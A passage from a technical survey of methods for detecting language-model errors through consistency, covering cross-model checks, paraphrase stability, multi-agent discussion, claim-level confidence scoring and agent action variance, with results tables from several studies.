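The tests used open models with 0.3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the mean AUROC for pairs in which the second model was at least five percentage points more accurate than the first.

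| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Asking the second model whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Second model answers, and a program compares the texts | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy of the first model, ten samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

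Perplexity outperformed cross-model entropy by the most on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where one token determines the answer. Having the second model answer the question itself worked best on three of the four sets, by a wide margin on mathematics, but it takes more compute because the model has to write its own solution.

The second model can also assign high perplexity to a correct answer because its wording is unusual, a weakness shared by all measures based on token probabilities. This may explain the method's worst result. When Qwen2.5 7B was the second model for Mistral 7B's TriviaQA answers, the method's AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for the entropy of Mistral's own predictions. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the two models, which were almost equally accurate, had the same gaps in knowledge. But Mistral's perplexity on its own answers had an even lower AUROC of 0.30, so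 the poor result may be at least partly due to using perplexity on these answers.

### Errors that models share

All cross-model methods fail when the other model makes the same mistake, which is likely if both learned it from the same texts. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. Each question has three wrong options, so two models that are both wrong will sometimes agree by chance. The expected rate of chance agreement accounts for how often each model chose each letter when wrong.

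| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% |

The excess was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus. Each model's samples also mostly agreed on these shared errors, so neither self-consistency nor a comparison between the two companies' models would have detected them. If GPT-4.1 missed about half of the 46 questions, as it did overall, Sonnet shared roughly four in ten of its errors. That is far more than the 9.6% that Tan and colleagues found with open questions and a stricter definition. Flawed questions may explain part of the overlap, since all four models were marked wrong on six of the 46.

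Checking answers against a second model also produces false alarms whenever the second model is wrong and the first is right. Suppose the first model answers 1,000 questions the same way in every sample, and 150 of those answers are wrong. If the second model repeats 10% of the errors and disagrees with 10% of the correct answers, the comparison flags 135 errors and 85 correct answers. If it repeats 40% of the errors instead, the comparison flags only 90 errors and the same 85 correct answers.

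A judge model has the same limits, which may be why GPT-4o missed most of Llama 3 8B's confident, repeated errors in the DECK experiment. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites a finding that judges without a reference answer agree with human experts mainly on questions the judges could have answered correctly themselves. The remaining option for a mistake that most models share is to check an outside source, though a web search may return the same pages the models learned the error from.

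## Does the model still agree with itself when the question is reworded?

Running one prompt repeatedly tests only the effect of randomness in sampling. Suppose someone asks a model ten times "Did the railway bridge open before 1965?" and gets ten yeses, then asks ten times "Was the railway bridge opened earlier than 1965?" and gets ten noes. Semantic entropy and the pairwise conflict rate are zero for each prompt, yet ten of the twenty answers are wrong.

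The conflict appears when the tester compares answers across wordings. For two wordings $x$ and $x'$, the chance that an answer to one conflicts with an answer to the other is

$$D(x, x') = \sum_{y}\sum_{y'} p(y \mid x)\, p(y' \mid x')\, C(y, y')$$

Here it is 1, although $D(x)$ and $D(x')$ are both 0. Entropy can show the same thing. If the tester picks a wording at random for each sample, the entropy of the pooled answers has two parts:

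$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{answer} \mid \text{wording}) + I(\text{answer}; \text{wording})$$

The entropy of the answers pooled across wordings is the sum of the average entropy within each wording and the mutual information between wording and answer. Repeated runs of the same wording measure only the first part. In the example, the model always says yes to one wording and no to the other, so the pooled entropy of 0.69 nats comes entirely from the mutual information. A model that says yes half of the time to both wordings has the same pooled entropy, but all of it comes from the entropy within each wording.

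### How often the wording changes the answer

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 32B, on two sets of factual questions and two sets of math questions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that were too similar to the original or failed either of two checks for equal meaning. They also turned off random word choice in the models' answers, so only the wording of the question could change the answer.

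A model's average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but its answers to individual questions were much less stable. GPT-3.5's accuracy on SimpleQA was only 2.3 points lower when each question was scored by its majority grade across wordings than when it was scored by the original wording alone. Yet the original answer's grade differed from the majority on 22% of questions, and 40% of questions got at least two different grades. Across all models and question sets, these rates reached 23% and 47%.

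These figures compare grades, so they are not rates of contradiction. The grades for factual questions were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted", so an answer and a refusal count as a conflict, while two different wrong answers count as agreement. Some paraphrases may also have changed the question. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that both versions asked the same thing. Average accuracy on GSM8K fell by 3 to 6 points for every model, and a few percent of flawed paraphrases could explain much of that drop. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks didn't change their conclusions.

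The results also don't show that repeated sampling would have missed these changes. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.52 on one wording and 0.48 on another, its most probable answer flips, but ten sampled answers to either prompt would almost certainly reveal the uncertainty.

*Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) suggests that many flips happen when the model is already uncertain. For a model that answers questions about chest X-rays, the entropy of a single answer predicted whether rewording the question would flip it, with an AUROC of 0.823. Rejecting the most uncertain fifth of answers cut the flip rate from 12.1% to 5.7%. Almost two fifths of the flips were among the remaining answers, which the model was more certain of.

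For some questions, a model's answers vary far more when the question is reworded than when the same prompt is repeated. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked four models open survey questions, such as what a person's occupation is, 200 times each. Choosing at random among ten paraphrases instead of repeating one prompt raised the entropy of the answers by 0.98 nats on average. Changing only spaces and punctuation raised it by 0.01 nats. These questions have no single right answer, so the extra variety isn't a sign of error.

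A model's confidence in a single answer can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested five confidence scores on nine models, changing the instructions but not the question. GPT-4o's stated confidence in one of its answers ranged from 5% to 95%, depending on how they asked for it. Only token confidence and P(True) distinguished answers with different meanings better than random numbers did. For the question "What genre is Amen?", which refers to a TV comedy, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model stated at least 85% confidence in each of several answers, including drama and reggae.

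### Errors that another wording corrects

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026) sorts wrong answers into three types by rewording the questions. The tester tries about ten paraphrases of each question the model got wrong, combined with different instructions and sampling settings.

- If any attempt gives the right answer, the error is a *semantic illusion*. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. People answer "two" even though they know it was Noah.
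- If no attempt gives the right answer but at least one expresses doubt, the label is *expressed uncertainty*.
- If every attempt gives a wrong answer without expressing doubt, the error is a *confabulation*.

The study labelled errors by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, then measured how many of them seven uncertainty-based detectors missed. It did this once with ordinary instructions and once with an extra instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know".

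| Type of error | Share, ordinary instructions | Missed | Share, doubt invited | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 35.6% | 64% | 35.9% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 34.2% | 4% | 50.4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 22.9% | 32% | 30.8% |

The detectors were best at finding errors where the model expressed doubt, which users could often notice without help. With ordinary instructions, confabulations were no harder to detect than semantic illusions. When the instructions invited doubt, the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, but these were only 4% of errors, and the miss rate varied widely between detectors. Miss rates don't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a perfect score.

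The type of error mattered more for correction. Methods that use uncertainty to revise answers fixed about 30% of semantic illusions but only 2% to 4% of confabulations. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, because a right answer had already been found during labelling for every semantic illusion but for no confabulation. Methods that supply outside information fixed about 20% of confabulations.

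The labels are limited evidence of what a model knows. An error counts as a semantic illusion if the model gives the right answer in at least one attempt, and for these errors the right answer typically appeared on only 13% (Llama) or 17% (Gemma) of 30 paraphrases. The study's interpretation is that the model can access the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. But lucky guesses would look the same. A model that guesses right 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one right answer in ten independent attempts.

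By the same arithmetic, if 20% of a model's answers are "I don't know", ten attempts will include at least one such answer 89% of the time. The fall in confabulations from 36% to 4% therefore doesn't show that the models would usually express doubt.

Testing more wordings can reclassify a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper bound on the share of errors that no wording can correct. Labels based on ten paraphrases agreed well with those based on 30 (kappa of about 0.8), but the ten were a subset of the 30, which makes agreement more likely. The study also calls an answer "confident" whenever it contains no stated doubt, even if its token confidence is low.

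### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Both DECK and Farquhar et al. use "confabulation" for answers that vary. The meanings overlap, because an answer can vary without ever being right. For example, if work on the bridge began in 1961 and the model first answers 1958, it could then change its answer and still be wrong.

| Answers in further attempts | *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* | Farquhar and colleagues |
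|---|---|---|
| Always 1958 | Confabulation | Not a confabulation |
| 1958 or 1964, never 1961 | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| 1958 or 1961 | Semantic illusion | Confabulation |

Semantic entropy can detect the errors in the second and third rows but not the repeated errors in the first. Whether it "detects confabulations" therefore depends on the definition of confabulation.

### Different questions that need the same fact

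A tester can go beyond paraphrases and ask different questions that depend on the same fact. To say who was prime minister when work on the railway bridge began, for example, a model needs to know the year. Feng, Htut and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Uncertainty*, use such questions in a method called DiverseAgentEntropy:

1. The model writes several varied questions that require the fact.
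2. Five separate conversations with the same model, called agents, each start from a different question, one of them the original.
3. Each agent sees the question and answer of an agent that disagrees with it about the original question, and either keeps or revises its own answer. This continues until all the agents agree, they stop changing their answers, or they reach a limit on the number of rounds.
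4. The method computes the entropy of the final answers, giving less weight to agents that changed their answer often.

If there were $R$ rounds and agent $j$ changed its answer in $r_j$ of them, its weight is

$$w_j = \frac{R - r_j + 1}{\sum_k (R - r_k + 1)}$$

Suppose that after four rounds, three agents answer 1961 and two answer 1958. The first three changed their answers 0, 0 and 1 times, and the other two changed theirs 2 and 3 times. The answer 1961 then gets 14/19 of the weight, and the entropy is 0.58, compared with 0.67 if the agents were weighted equally.

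Feng and colleagues compared the method with semantic entropy, computed from five samples, on five question sets. With Claude 3 Sonnet, the method's overall AUROC was 0.833 and semantic entropy's was 0.792. With Llama 3 70B, the scores were 0.713 and 0.694. The discussion takes more computation than five samples, but that probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since the method did worse when all the agents discussed only the original question. It also did worse with varied questions but no discussion.

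When all five agents ended with the right answer, between 11% and 33% of their first answers had been wrong, depending on the model and question set. Feng and colleagues conclude that the model had learned these facts but didn't retrieve them reliably. Some agents may instead have followed a majority that happened to be right. On 50 questions whose answers the model hadn't learned, the agents settled on "I don't know" 54% of the time, failed to agree 36% of the time, and agreed on a wrong answer 10% of the time. Once agents have seen each other's answers, their agreement is no longer independent evidence, so disagreement before the discussion is worth recording too.

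### A neutral sentence before the question

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) keep the question's wording and put an irrelevant sentence on a related topic in front of it. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that artists can release an EP in any year. They sample 30 answers to the original question and 30 with various added sentences. *Cross-contextual consistency*, or C3, is one minus the distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

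The table gives the mean AUROC over 16 models for detecting wrong answers.

| Questions | Repeated sampling | Paraphrases | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU (statistics) | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

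C3 did best on all six sets, beating repeated sampling by 0.015 to 0.079. Paraphrasing did worse than repeating the original prompt on every set. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model writing the paraphrases sometimes changes the question's meaning. For example, swapping two names can reverse a question while keeping all its words.

It is somewhat surprising that C3 works this well, because a model that splits its answers evenly between 1958 and 1961 in both conditions has a distance of zero and therefore a perfect score. In practice, two samples of 30 answers from the same distribution will differ by chance, and they tend to differ more when the answers vary more. C3 may therefore detect ordinary disagreement as well as the effect of context.

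A model that repeats the same error can also get a perfect score. Wu and colleagues found many questions, particularly in statistics, on which models tended to make the same error with or without the added sentences.

### Questions linked by logic

Answers to different questions can also constrain each other. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) tests several kinds of link, including implication (if a golden retriever is a dog, it is a mammal) and mutual exclusivity (only one of two statements can be true). *Compositional Consistency-Guided Decoding for Three-Way Logical Question Answering* (2026) uses the link between a statement and its negation. If a model labels one "true", it must label the other "false", and if it labels one "unknown", it must label the other "unknown" too. Models can break this rule when they judge the two statements separately.

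Some answers can't all be true even though no two of them conflict. Suppose a model always answers that bridge A is older than bridge B, that B is older than C, and that C is older than A. Repeated sampling finds no disagreement, and an entailment model that compares the answers in pairs finds no contradiction.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, looked for such cycles in 12 models. They asked about every ordered pair in a set of items, such as which of two came first, and drew an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can be ordered so that every arrow points forward. The researchers estimated the order with the fewest backward arrows, then divided the number of backward arrows by half the number of ordered pairs. A set of 20 items has 380 ordered pairs, so GPT-4o's score of 4.2% in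 the table's first column means 8 backward arrows. Finding the best order is computationally hard, so the scores are upper bounds.

The table gives the scores of five of the models on three sets of dated items and on the positions of US states.

| Model | Art | Ancient | Recent | States, east–west | States, north–south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
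| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 88.2% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 21.2% | 57.1% | 63.0% | 79.5% | 79.0% |

None of the 12 models was fully consistent. Lin and colleagues attribute many of the east–west errors to comparisons of negative longitudes. Qwen3 235B's inconsistency scores are oddly high for such a large model. It did well on a family-tree task, so the set-up may have affected those scores. The family-tree prompt contained enough facts to determine every relationship, so the score for that task is an error rate. It was 2.0% for o4-mini, 8.8% for Qwen3 235B and 9.8% for DeepSeek-R1.

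These scores don't separate stable conflicts from random ones. If a model's answer about which of two items came first varies between samples, chance alone can produce a cycle. Sampling each comparison several times would show which cycles persist. A low score also doesn't mean the answers are accurate, since a model that got every comparison backwards would be perfectly consistent.

Giving a model related tasks can expose similar contradictions in longer work. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that models sometimes called a step in a proof a bug, then kept the same supposed bug when they rewrote the proof.

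### Uncertainty or suggestibility?

A model that gives the same answer when a question is reworded may still change it when contradicted. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that Qwen3 30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they showed the model a made-up discussion in which other AI agents all gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

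The drop was smaller in the main tests. When the other agents all gave the same false answer, the same model still answered 62% of one group of questions correctly and 81% of another, so the result depends heavily on the questions and the set-up. The model was much more accurate when one of six agents gave the right answer. Asking it to reconsider its answer also helped in nearly every test.

Xu and colleagues had formed the two groups by *neighbour consistency*, which is how often the model answers the target question correctly, multiplied by the geometric mean of the same rate for related questions. If a model is always right about the target and right 100%, 90% and 40% of the time on three related questions, the score is 0.71. In tests with one piece of interference from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 28.8 points on the 35% of questions with the lowest scores and by 17.6 points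 on the 35% with the highest. Familiarity may explain part of this difference, because the high-scoring questions were also easier and about better-known subjects. Computing the score requires the right answers to all the questions, so it can't flag errors when the correct answer is unknown.

A model can reasonably change its answer when other agents disagree, because their answers are evidence. Suppose a model gives 1961 a probability of 95%, the only alternative is 1958, and each agent is right 80% of the time. Each independent vote for 1958 multiplies the odds in its favour by four. After three votes, the odds are 64 to 19, so the model should switch to 1958 with a confidence of 77%. If the second and third agents only copied the first, the model should still give 1961 a probability of 83%. Whether a switch is reasonable therefore depends on the evidence the model has about the agents'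 accuracy and independence.

Content that has no bearing on the answer tests suggestibility better, because a change in the answer can't then be a reasonable response to new information. In another condition, Xu and colleagues had the agents state true facts about a wrong candidate without answering the question, such as facts about Leibniz when the right answer was Newton. Accuracy again fell sharply on the questions with low neighbour consistency. The neutral sentences used for C3 also contain no evidence.

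Leading questions can also bias a model's answers. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that "Is it not correct that...?" can encourage a model to agree with the questioner, so it uses neutral pairs such as "Is it true that" and "Is it false that" instead.

Paraphrasing should leave a measure of uncertainty unchanged, but real evidence should change it. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* tests for both, because a constant output would look perfectly stable. The paper's own measure mostly passed, but it changed when the same evidence appeared in a different order.

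Using pressure to detect errors requires knowing whether it changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Xu and colleagues can't show this because they tested only answers that were correct at the start. If a false consensus overturns 40% of both right and wrong answers, the test measures only suggestibility, and its AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC rises to 0.7 if the consensus overturns 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, in which case the test contains information about the model's uncertainty.

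## How does this work for long answers and for agents?

Most of the answers discussed so far give a single fact. A biography or a report contains dozens, and the model may know some of them and guess others. One disagreement score for the whole text can't separate the known facts from the guesses, and it becomes less informative as the text gets longer. Suppose two sampled answers cover the same 20 facts and independently have a 5% chance of conflicting on each one. They agree on 19 facts on average, yet they conflict somewhere 64% of the time. Semantic entropy has a similar problem, because two long answers rarely entail each other in full, so almost every sample ends up in its own group.

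A single token is too small a unit because it rarely has a meaning by itself. Liang and colleagues place *claims*, which are short statements of one fact, between units that are too small and units that are too large. Most methods for long answers score each claim separately.

### Scoring each claim

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to do this. The simplest works like SelfCheckGPT but scores claims instead of sentences. A language model splits the answer into claims, and an entailment model compares each claim with the full text of each sampled answer. The confidence in a claim is its average result across the samples.

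If $s$ is a claim and $y_1, \dots, y_M$ are the samples, the confidence is

$$c(s) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \eta(y_j, s)$$

Here $\eta$ can be the probability that the sample entails the claim, or one minus the probability that the sample contradicts it. The two versions differ when a sample doesn't mention the fact.

For example, a model might write this biography of an invented engineer: "Ruth Calder was a civil engineer. She was born in 1908. She won a medal for bridge design in 1949." The table compares these three claims with five samples and simplifies every judgment to 0 or 1.

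| Claim | Samples supporting it | Contradicting it | Omitting it | Entailment score | Non-contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil engineer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Born in 1908 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Medal in 1949 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The average entailment score of 0.53 would suggest a mediocre biography, although one claim is stable and two are doubtful for different reasons. The samples contradict each other only on the birth year, so that is the only claim on which at least one of them must be wrong. The four samples that don't mention the medal could all be correct, because a short biography has to leave things out.

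Omissions help find errors, although Fadeeva and colleagues treat them as irrelevant because a missing claim doesn't make a text less factual. Bouchard and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick on 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about topics such as chemical elements and mountains, with ten samples each. The entailment score, which counts an omission against a claim, beat the non-contradiction score in all ten combinations of model and question set. Its AUROC for detecting false claims was 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other topics.

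These results are compatible. Leaving out a fact does not make an answer wrong, but a detail that appears in only one of six answers is more likely to be invented than one that appears in all of them. Part of the advantage may come from the grading, however. A language model graded each claim by comparing it with the subject's Wikipedia article. Obscure true facts are likely to be missing from both the samples and the article. If the grader marked them as wrong, the entailment score would be counted as right for flagging true claims.

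The scores can also be used to edit the answer. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-confidence half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims, accuracy rose from 72% to about 90%. Out of every 100 claims, this filter keeps about 45 true claims and 5 false ones. It deletes about 23 false claims and 27 true ones, so more than half of the deleted claims are true. The researchers warn that the shortened text sounds more certain than the original, so their software keeps the deleted claims and their scores available.

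### Matching claims across answers

The same fact appears in different words and places across samples. One sample may contain "born in 1908", and another "aged 41 when she won the medal in 1949". Comparing each claim with the full text of each sample lets the entailment model match the different wordings. This takes 250 comparisons for 25 claims and ten samples.

The alternative is to split the samples as well and find each claim's closest counterpart. For claims, this would take about 6,250 comparisons per question, which Bouchard and colleagues considered too much computation, so they tried it only with whole sentences. Their formula can also miss contradictions because it takes the highest value of $\eta$ over all the sentences in a sample. If $\eta$ measures non-contradiction, any unrelated sentence gets a value near 1, so a sample that gives a different birth year still counts as compatible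 if it contains one sentence about something else.

A more elaborate method merges the claims from all the answers into a graph and links each claim to the answers that entail it. Claims with many links to well-connected answers count as more certain. *SeSE* (2025) scores such a graph with an entropy measure, while Bouchard and colleagues used standard measures of how central a claim is. The central claims were the reliable ones, but the graph method's AUROC was within 0.01 of the simple method's in every combination. With ten samples, the graph method needs about 31 extra calls to a language model, compared with 11 for the simple method.

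Other methods avoid matching by turning each claim into a question. *IUQ* (2026) does this to test what the model knows about a fact apart from the text around it. Bouchard and colleagues found this approach worked worst, with an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.65. In their example, the natural question for the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so correct answers can differ. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this but gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues had better results in 2024 with larger units containing several facts.

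### Assigning token confidence to a claim

Scores based on token probabilities don't need samples, but they can also be hard to match to claims. The model that splits the answer into claims rewrites the text, so a claim such as "Ruth Calder was born in Leeds" may not appear in the answer word for word. Fadeeva and colleagues map each claim back to the words it came from, then combine those words' scores.

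A word can belong to several claims. In "She was born in Leeds in 1908", "She was born" belongs to both the claim about the place and the claim about the year. Fadeeva and colleagues count function words as certain. When they highlight doubtful text for the user, they leave out any word that also belongs to a reliable claim.

Repeated facts also complicate scoring. If an answer gives a birth year as 1908 and repeats it three paragraphs later, the model will probably write it with high confidence the second time, because it can copy the year from its own text. The claim's score then depends on which mention the software uses. Sampling whole answers avoids this because the model generates the year again in each sample.

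*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) instead trains the model to list its claims and state its confidence in each before writing the final answer. The limits of stated confidence discussed earlier apply here too.

### Kernel Token Contradiction

Kernel Token Contradiction (KTC) looks for contradictions among the tokens the model could have written next, using only the probabilities from a single pass. In the main example in *Kernel Token Contradiction*, a model's answer contains nine claims, of which only the price, $1,699, is wrong. After writing "$1,", the model gave high probability to both "699" and "499", which would make incompatible prices. After "$1,699 with", it split probability between "an" and "the", which doesn't affect the facts. KTC flagged only the price, whereas Claim Conditioned Probability, the method of Fadeeva and colleagues, also flagged several correct claims.

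The algorithm takes the 24 most probable candidates at each position and has four steps:

1. **Compare the candidates.** The researchers counted which tokens appear directly before or after each token in Wikipedia and kept the most frequent ones, usually three to five. Tokens with the same neighbours can replace each other in a sentence, which KTC treats as a sign of contradiction. If $N_i$ is the set of neighbours of token $i$, the non-contradiction score is $w_{ij} = 1 - |N_i \cap N_j| / \min(|N_i|, |N_j|)$. It is set to 1 if one token is the beginning of the other.
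2. **Build a kernel.** The scores become the weights of a graph with Laplacian $L$, to which KTC applies the heat kernel $\kappa = \exp(-\tau L)$, as in kernel language entropy.
3. **Add the probabilities.** With $\Pi$ as the diagonal matrix of the candidates' probabilities, the combined kernel is $\Pi^{1/2} \kappa\, \Pi^{1/2}$, scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1.
4. **Compute the entropy** of the combined kernel's eigenvalues.

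A claim's score is the product of the scores of its tokens.

The entropy is high only if several candidates are probable and the graph has few strong links. Suppose two candidates have a probability of almost 0.5 each and the other 22 have almost none. With $\tau = 0.3$, one of the recommended settings, the score is 0.69 if all 24 candidates contradict each other and 0.05 if none do. If only the two probable candidates contradict each other, the score is still just 0.08, because the graph links both of them to the 22 improbable ones. KTC therefore works best where nearly all the candidates contradict each other, as prices do. It could miss a conflict between two probable words if the rest of the list is unrelated.

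The Wikipedia comparison is also approximate. On a scale where 1 means no contradiction, pairs of synonyms averaged 0.86 and pairs of different months averaged 0.24, as intended. But pairs of different animals averaged 0.83, so uncertainty between "cat" and "dog" would score almost the same as uncertainty between "car" and "automobile".

The researchers tested KTC on 698 hand-labelled answers in English, French, German and Spanish, containing 9,359 claims. The 16 models were small or older ones from families such as Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2. The table shows each method with the settings that gave it the highest AUROC. The third column is the average precision among the claims each method ranks as most suspicious, up to the point where it has found 20% of the errors.

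| Method | AUROC | Precision, first 20% of errors | Added time, as a share of writing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTC | 0.680 | 0.748 | 6%, ordinary processor |
| Claim Conditioned Probability | 0.691 | 0.633 | 135%, graphics processor |
| Token scores weighted by importance (SAR) | 0.677 | 0.651 | 13%, graphics processor |
| Entropy of the next token | 0.673 | 0.696 | 3%, ordinary processor |

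KTC takes little compute and its top warnings are more often right, but across all claims it barely beats plain token entropy, which doesn't account for meaning. Its lead in precision may not be stable. On 4,673 further answers with automatic labels, Claim Conditioned Probability matched KTC's precision and had a higher AUROC (0.775, against KTC's best of 0.752).

The study didn't test any method that samples several answers, so it can't show whether KTC detects errors as well as sampling does. Sampling clearly takes more compute, though. Bouchard and colleagues found that five samples were typically enough for claim scores, and generating five more answers of the same length takes about five times the compute of generating one, before any comparisons.

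### Contradictions inside one answer

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, tested each sentence in encyclopedia-style texts written by language models. They showed the model the text up to that sentence, had it write another sentence about the same fact, and compared the two. They found contradictions for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences, 15.7% of GPT-4's and 22.9% of those from Vicuna 13B, a small open model. A reader wouldn't necessarily find this many conflicts in the original texts, because the new sentences aren't part of them.

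In one case, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955, then gave 1960 on a second attempt. According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957. Both sentences were false in 63.1% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, so choosing the more plausible one would often have kept an error. Mündler and colleagues instead had a model delete the conflicting detail, which left "William T. Freeman was born in the United States."

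Their method measures disagreement between samples, one sentence at a time. They left conflicts between different parts of a text to future work. Such conflicts should be rarer than disagreements between samples, because the model generates each sentence based on the earlier ones and tends to stay consistent with them. The absence of internal conflicts is therefore weak evidence that a text's claims are true.

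*Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 25 recent models gave contradictory responses to 2,415 deliberately difficult prompts about images. A response counted as contradictory only if it made incompatible claims about the same thing under the same conditions and never resolved the conflict. Each model answered with its reasoning mode on and off, and the test covered only the final response.

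| Model | Contradictory responses, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.75% | 0.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.18% | 0.44% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.54% | 0.27% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.62% | 3.11% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 26.87% | 34.49% |

The smallest model contradicted itself more often with reasoning on, while the others in the table did so less often. The exact rates are uncertain because a language model, Seed-2.0-Pro, judged the responses. On a separate set of responses labelled by people, only 54% of the contradictions it reported were real, so the best models' low rates could consist largely of false alarms. Those rates also exclude any contradiction in visible reasoning that the judge had already counted as a different fault.

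Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested much longer texts in *Lost in Stories*. They asked models for 2,000 stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used o4-mini to find inconsistencies. GPT-5 had 0.11 inconsistencies per 10,000 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.52 and MiniMax-M1, an open model, had 3.45. The number of inconsistencies grew roughly in proportion to length. These counts include faults other than contradictions, such as sudden changes of style.

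In two Qwen3 models, the faulty passages had higher token entropy than the text as a whole. Low token confidence is therefore some indication of these errors, perhaps because the model is choosing a detail again instead of copying it from the earlier text. Li and colleagues compared only averages, so their finding doesn't show how well entropy would identify individual errors.

Readers also notice conflicts within an answer, but not always correctly. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of how people check long answers. One reader asked why a text said something had been observed in 1054 and then said it was first detected in 1968. Both dates could be right if the subject was the Crab Nebula, because astronomers recorded the exploding star in 1054 and discovered the pulsar it left behind in 1968.

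### When agents take different actions

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action such as a web search, reading the result, and choosing the next action until it finishes the task. Two runs can therefore differ in their actions as well as their final answers.

In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested agents based on four models on 200 HotpotQA questions. Each agent answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The agents had tools to search for document titles, open a document, and submit the answer. Mehta counted how many distinct sequences of actions each agent used in its ten runs on a question.

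| Model | Accuracy, all questions | At most two sequences | Four or more | Gap on easy questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 86.5% | 41.2% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 85.9% | 53.1% | 6.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 86.4% | 60.3% | −0.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 82.3% | 64.7% | 11.2 points |

Agents that acted consistently were right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% for those that used four or more different sequences of actions. Question difficulty could explain this gap, since harder questions would lead to both more varied searches and more errors. Mehta therefore grouped the questions by how often all four models answered them correctly. Among the 132 easiest questions, the gap was much smaller, and it disappeared for Claude.

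A second check, which adjusted for difficulty across all the questions, gave similar results. The correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for both GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude, so difficulty seems to explain most of the correlation for three of the models. Mehta attributes Claude's result to its high accuracy, which left few errors to predict. The adjustment may also be too strong. A model's own results make up a quarter of the difficulty measure, so adjusting for difficulty removes part of the effect being studied.

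The cause of the disagreement matters less to a user who wants to know which answers to check. A signal that only detects difficult questions is still useful if the user has no other way to recognise them.

### Different actions, same answer

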